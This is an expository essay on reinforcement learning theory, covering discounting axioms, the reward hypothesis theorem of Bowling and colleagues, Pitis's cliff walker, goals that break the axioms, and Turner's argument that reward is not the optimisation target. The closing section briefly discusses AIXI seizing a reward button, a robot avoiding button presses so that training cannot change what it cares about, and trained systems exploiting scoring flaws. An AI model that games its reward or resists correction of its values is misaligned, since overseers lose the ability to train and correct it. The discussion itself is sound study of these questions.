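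An agent that follows the formula keeps to its plans. Before transition x, the agent values continuing with h at r(x) + γ(x)·U(h) and continuing with h′ at r(x) + γ(x)·U(h′). If γ(x) is positive, it ranks the two continuations the same way before and after x, and if γ(x) is 0, it had no preference between them beforehand. So no single formula of this kind can describe an agent that plans to wait for 110 dollars and then takes 100. Nor can one describe an agent that maximises reward over a moving window, because a step outside the window today can be inside it tomorrow. A new formula for each decision could still describe either agent, as in Lattimore and Hutter's game between present and future selves.

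### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton made a much broader claim in 2004 with his reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that if McCarthy and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build an intelligent machine.

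To make the claim precise, Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of gambles, where each gamble gives a probability to each of several finite histories. The goal doesn't mention the environment, which only determines which gambles are available. They then ask when some reward and some transition-dependent factor produce the same ranking. Four of their five conditions are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

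1. Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. It may be equally happy with an apple or a banana, but it can't lack a view.
2. Transitivity: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate.
3. Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate. The chocolate is equally likely in both and shouldn't affect the choice.
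4. Continuity: if the agent ranks an apple above a banana and a banana above chocolate, there is some probability at which a gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana.

Together these axioms guarantee that the agent ranks gambles by the expected value of some number U assigned to each history. A designer can then define the reward for each transition as the amount by which it raises U. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so computing it may require a complete memory of the past.

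The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. It requires each transition x to have a factor γ(x) from 0 to 1 such that putting x in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by γ(x), whatever the histories are. Bowling and colleagues express this through gambles alone. For any A and B, the agent must be indifferent between these two:

- x followed by A with probability 1/(1+γ(x)), and otherwise B
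- x followed by B with probability 1/(1+γ(x)), and otherwise A

Suppose that A is worth 20, B is worth 5, and x is a step of waiting with no reward and a factor of 0.8. Waiting reduces A to 16 and B to 4. The first gamble gives the delayed A with probability 5/9 and the immediate B with probability 4/9, so it is worth (5·16 + 4·5)/9 = 100/9. The second gives the delayed B with probability 5/9 and the immediate A with probability 4/9, so it is worth (5·4 + 4·20)/9, which is also 100/9. If the factor is 1, the probabilities are equal, and the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent to which history is delayed.

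The theorem of Bowling and colleagues is that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has a reward r(x) and a factor γ(x) for which U obeys the formula. The proof needs little beyond the von Neumann–Morgenstern result. Set the value of the empty history to 0 and let r(x) be the value of x on its own. Taking A to be any history h and B to be the empty history, the fifth axiom gives

[ U(x, then h) + γ(x)·0 ] / (1+γ(x)) = [ r(x) + γ(x)·U(h) ] / (1+γ(x))

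Multiplying by 1+γ(x) gives the formula. Conversely, if the formula holds, U(x, then h) − γ(x)·U(h) equals r(x) for every h. Equating this expression for two histories and rearranging gives the axiom.

As in Koopmans's theorem, the designer therefore doesn't choose the factor separately from the goal. If one round of a task is worth 10 and two rounds are worth 18, the second round adds 8, so the factor on a round is 0.8.

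### Factors above 1

Pitis derived nearly the same formula in 2019, but without the upper limit on the factor. His seven axioms govern preferences over prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy, instead of preferences over histories. A prospect includes every possible outcome, whereas the history of an agent that took a terrible risk and escaped harm leaves out the harm that could have followed.

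His time-consistency axiom means that the agent ranks all gambles on later plans the same way before and after an action. Its utility scales at those two times can therefore differ only in zero point and unit, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do. The shift in zero point is the reward for the action, and the change of unit is the factor. The factor must be positive, but nothing so far requires it to be below 1.

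Pitis uses a walker on a cliff to show that a constant factor is too restrictive. There are three parallel paths, high, middle and low, and at each step the walker can stay on the same path or jump down one level. These are the values of some of the walker's plans:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Stay on the high path for ever | 50 |
| Stay on the middle path for ever | 0 |
| From the high path, jump down at each of the next two steps | 70 |
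| The same, after one more step on the high path | 60 |
| From the middle path, jump down at once | 80 |
| The same, after one more step on the middle path | 70 |

With a constant γ, the third and fourth rows make the reward for a step on the high path 60 − 70γ, and the last two rows make the reward for a step on the middle path 70 − 80γ. The middle path's reward is higher by 10 − 10γ, which is positive for every γ below 1, so staying on the middle path for ever should be worth more than staying on the high path. But in the first two rows, staying on the high path is worth more. Letting the discount factor vary between steps removes the conflict. For example, a step on the high path can have a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, while a step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875.

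A factor above 1 is also possible. Suppose the walker who tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time, and then jumps down for a value of 80. With a reward of 25 and a factor of 1.2 on each attempt, the value X of trying to stay up satisfies

X = 25 + 1.2·(0.5·X + 0.5·80)

so X is 182.5. A walker who never slipped would collect an infinite total, but the probability of that is zero.

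Earlier derivations by Meyer and Epstein ruled out such factors by requiring every conceivable stream to have a bounded value. Pitis replies that an agent needn't put a value on impossible streams, just as a chess player needn't evaluate a game that consists of the same opening move repeated for ever. Bowling and colleagues use finite histories, so they have no infinite totals to avoid, and for them the limit of 1 is a choice. They show that without it their fifth axiom amounts to a simpler one, that putting the same transition in front of two gambles never changes their order. (They state this for factors of 0 as well, but a factor of 0 makes all continuations equally good and so breaks the simpler axiom.)

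A designer can often keep a constant γ anyway. Pitis proves that if a best policy exists, then for any γ below 1 there are rewards that give the best policy its true value. The reward for each action is the value of taking it and behaving optimally afterwards, minus γ times the expected best value of the next state. But these rewards can rank inferior policies wrongly, as they do for the walker who never jumps. An agent that can't find the best policy may therefore pick the worse of two it can follow. The designer also needs to know the best values to set these rewards, which means having already solved the problem.

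### Goals that break an axiom

Completeness is the easiest axiom to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the philosopher Ruth Chang on values that may have no common measure, such as happiness and justice. Being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two careers would take whichever paid a dollar more, while someone who can't compare them might still be undecided. A reward gives each career a number, so a designer who can't compare them still has to rank them or treat them as equal.

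Strict priorities violate continuity. Suppose an owner wants the robot to deliver mail but never to risk injuring someone, however small the chance and however much mail it could deliver. Then no gamble between a large delivery and an injury is as good as a small, safe delivery. Any finite penalty for injury makes some risk acceptable. With a penalty of 1.5 million, for example, the robot will give up a safe reward of 5 for a likely reward of 20 if the chance of injury is below about one in 100,000. Hausner showed in 1953 that without continuity, the value of an outcome is a list of numbers in order of priority instead of a single number.

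Few owners would insist on a strict priority, since a robot that avoided every risk of injury could never leave its charging point. A very large penalty probably describes accurately what most owners want.

Constraints are harder to dismiss, because engineers use them all the time. A robot might have to deliver as much mail as possible while its expected energy balance stays at 0 or above. Bowling and colleagues show that such a goal can break independence, and three histories are enough to see how:

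| Gamble | Expected mail | Expected energy balance | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 20 | −1 | No |
| C | 0 | +1 | Yes |
| Coin toss between A and C | 2.5 | +0.5 | Yes |
| Coin toss between B and C | 10 | 0 | Yes |

The owner prefers A to B, because B breaks the constraint, but prefers the coin toss that includes B to the one that includes A. Once the coin has landed on B, an owner who applies the constraint again will want to switch to A. B was acceptable only because of what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, and Bowling and colleagues consider that a strange reason for choosing it.

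Abel and colleagues say that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives, and refer to a paradox that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a certain 1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of 5 million to an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of 1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain 1 million to prefer the 11 per cent chance of 1 million too.

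But some cautious agents satisfy all five axioms. One is Pitera and Stettner's cautious agent, if it doesn't discount its total reward S. Setting U = (e^(θS) − 1)/θ, where θ is again negative, gives the same ranking as their criterion, and

U(x, then h) = (e^(θr(x)) − 1)/θ + e^(θr(x)) · U(h)

This is the same formula with a new reward and a factor of e^(θr(x)), which is at most 1 if rewards are never negative. With θ = −0.2, a reward of 4 becomes 2.75 and a reward of 10 becomes 4.32. The factor on a transition with a reward of 10 is only 0.14, because a richer agent cares less about further gains.

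A penalty on variance can't fit in this way. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty is large, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. A policy that doesn't remember the first reward can't do this. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and suggest recording the first reward in the state. This makes the right behaviour possible, but the penalty also violates independence. If the penalty is four times the variance, the agent prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, but prefers a certain 0 to an even chance of 1 or 0.

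### Goals about policies

In 2021, David Abel, Will Dabney and others started from a designer's specification of which policies are acceptable in a given MDP. They found two kinds of specification that no reward on the MDP's own states can match.

In the first kind, the designer cares about what the agent would do in a situation it never reaches. For example, the designer may want a robot to stay put if it is in the left-hand room and to move if it is in the right-hand room. A robot that always stays on the left never reaches the right-hand room, so its rewards don't depend on what it would do there. Bowling and colleagues rule out such goals by assuming that policies are ranked only by the histories they produce, and Pitis has an axiom to the same effect. A designer who worries that someone might carry the robot into the right-hand room can include that room as a possible starting point,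 and a reward can then express the preference.

In the second kind, the right action in one state depends on the agent's action in another. Suppose an owner wants the robot to turn left at one of two crossroads and right at the other, but doesn't mind which is which. If left-then-right and right-then-left are both optimal, then both turns achieve the best value at each crossroads. By the Bellman equation, turning left at both is then optimal too, which the owner didn't want. This goal breaks the fifth axiom because the preferred turn at the second crossroads depends on the turn at the first. The remedy here is to record the first turn in the state. Abel and others described a general way to do this in 2022.

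Which goals a reward can express therefore depends heavily on what information it may use. Bowling and colleagues let the reward come from a designer who observes more than the agent does, so it can express many goals that a reward based on the agent's latest observation could not. They also distinguish a person's goals from the person's behaviour in pursuing them, to answer the objection that people often violate the axioms. This distinction preserves the theorem, but it limits the reward hypothesis to goals that someone can state consistently.

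Abel and colleagues conclude only that designers should know what they give up by writing a goal as a reward, and should consider other ways of stating goals, such as constraints or logical conditions. Their other two criticisms concern the study of agency more directly. Researchers have a standard model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent, since a method like Q-learning is only one example of an agent. Researchers also tend to treat learning as a search that stops once the agent has found a good policy, whereas an agent in a changing world may have to keep adapting for ever. These criticisms don't challenge the mathematics of discounting, but they suggest that it describes the problems agents face better than it describes the agents themselves.

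### Learning from reward and aiming at reward

Even if a designer's goal fits the formula, an agent that learns from the reward may not have reward as its goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses the reward over completing the task if it can have only one. Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't usually produce such agents.

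His argument starts from what the reward does during training. In policy-gradient methods, a program lets a neural network act, then adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to give reward whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The adjustments strengthen whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns that the button causes the adjustments, it has no obvious reason to press the button, because training never strengthened a tendency to act for the button's sake. A robot that cares about tidy rooms might even avoid pressing it, since further adjustments could make the robot care less about tidiness.

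One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects equally for anything that always comes with the reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours reaching the goal, reaching red objects and getting reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people whose main aim is to have as many descendants as possible.

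The convergence theorems for methods like Q-learning don't show that real agents will seek reward either, because the theorems only apply if the agent keeps exploring. Turner gives the example of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. An agent that met the theorems' conditions would eventually go there and try it, but a real agent can choose never to.

One reply is that some agents are built to aim at reward. AIXI compares plans by their expected reward and would seize the reward button if that brought more. Turner accepts this but doubts that any real training process leads to AIXI. He originally thought that his essay's main lessons applied more widely, but in 2023 he added a note limiting it to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. He accepts that training on many different tasks could strengthen reasoning about reward, because reward may be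 the only thing the tasks have in common. A later review of the essay agrees that nobody should assume agents seek reward by definition, but expresses some sympathy for critics who think Turner goes too far.

Critics also point to trained systems that exploit flaws in their scoring. This is weaker evidence than it seems if the system exploited similar flaws during training, because training would have strengthened the exploit whether or not the system aimed for a high score. A better test is to put the system in a new situation where the exploit no longer brings reward.

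The two loops provide one. Suppose the owner trains the robot until it always takes the long loop, then stops the training and moves the reward of 20 to the short loop. A robot that acts from fixed habits will keep taking the long loop for no reward. A robot that plans for reward will switch as soon as it learns of the change. A robot whose training continues may also switch, but only after trying the short loop often enough. *Two notions of a goal*, a post from December 2025, makes a related distinction between a state that an agent steers towards and a measure of its success. An agent that has finished training still steers its actions but no longer learns, whereas people do both at the same time.

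Turner's argument is compatible with the theorem of Bowling and colleagues because the two concern different rewards. In the theorem, the reward is a way of writing down preferences, so an agent with consistent preferences has one even if nobody sends it a signal. In this sense, the robot that cares about tidy rooms maximises a reward for tidy rooms, although its training signal came from a button. The two rewards may agree at every step of training, but they differ when the robot can get one without the other, for instance by pressing the button in an untidy room.
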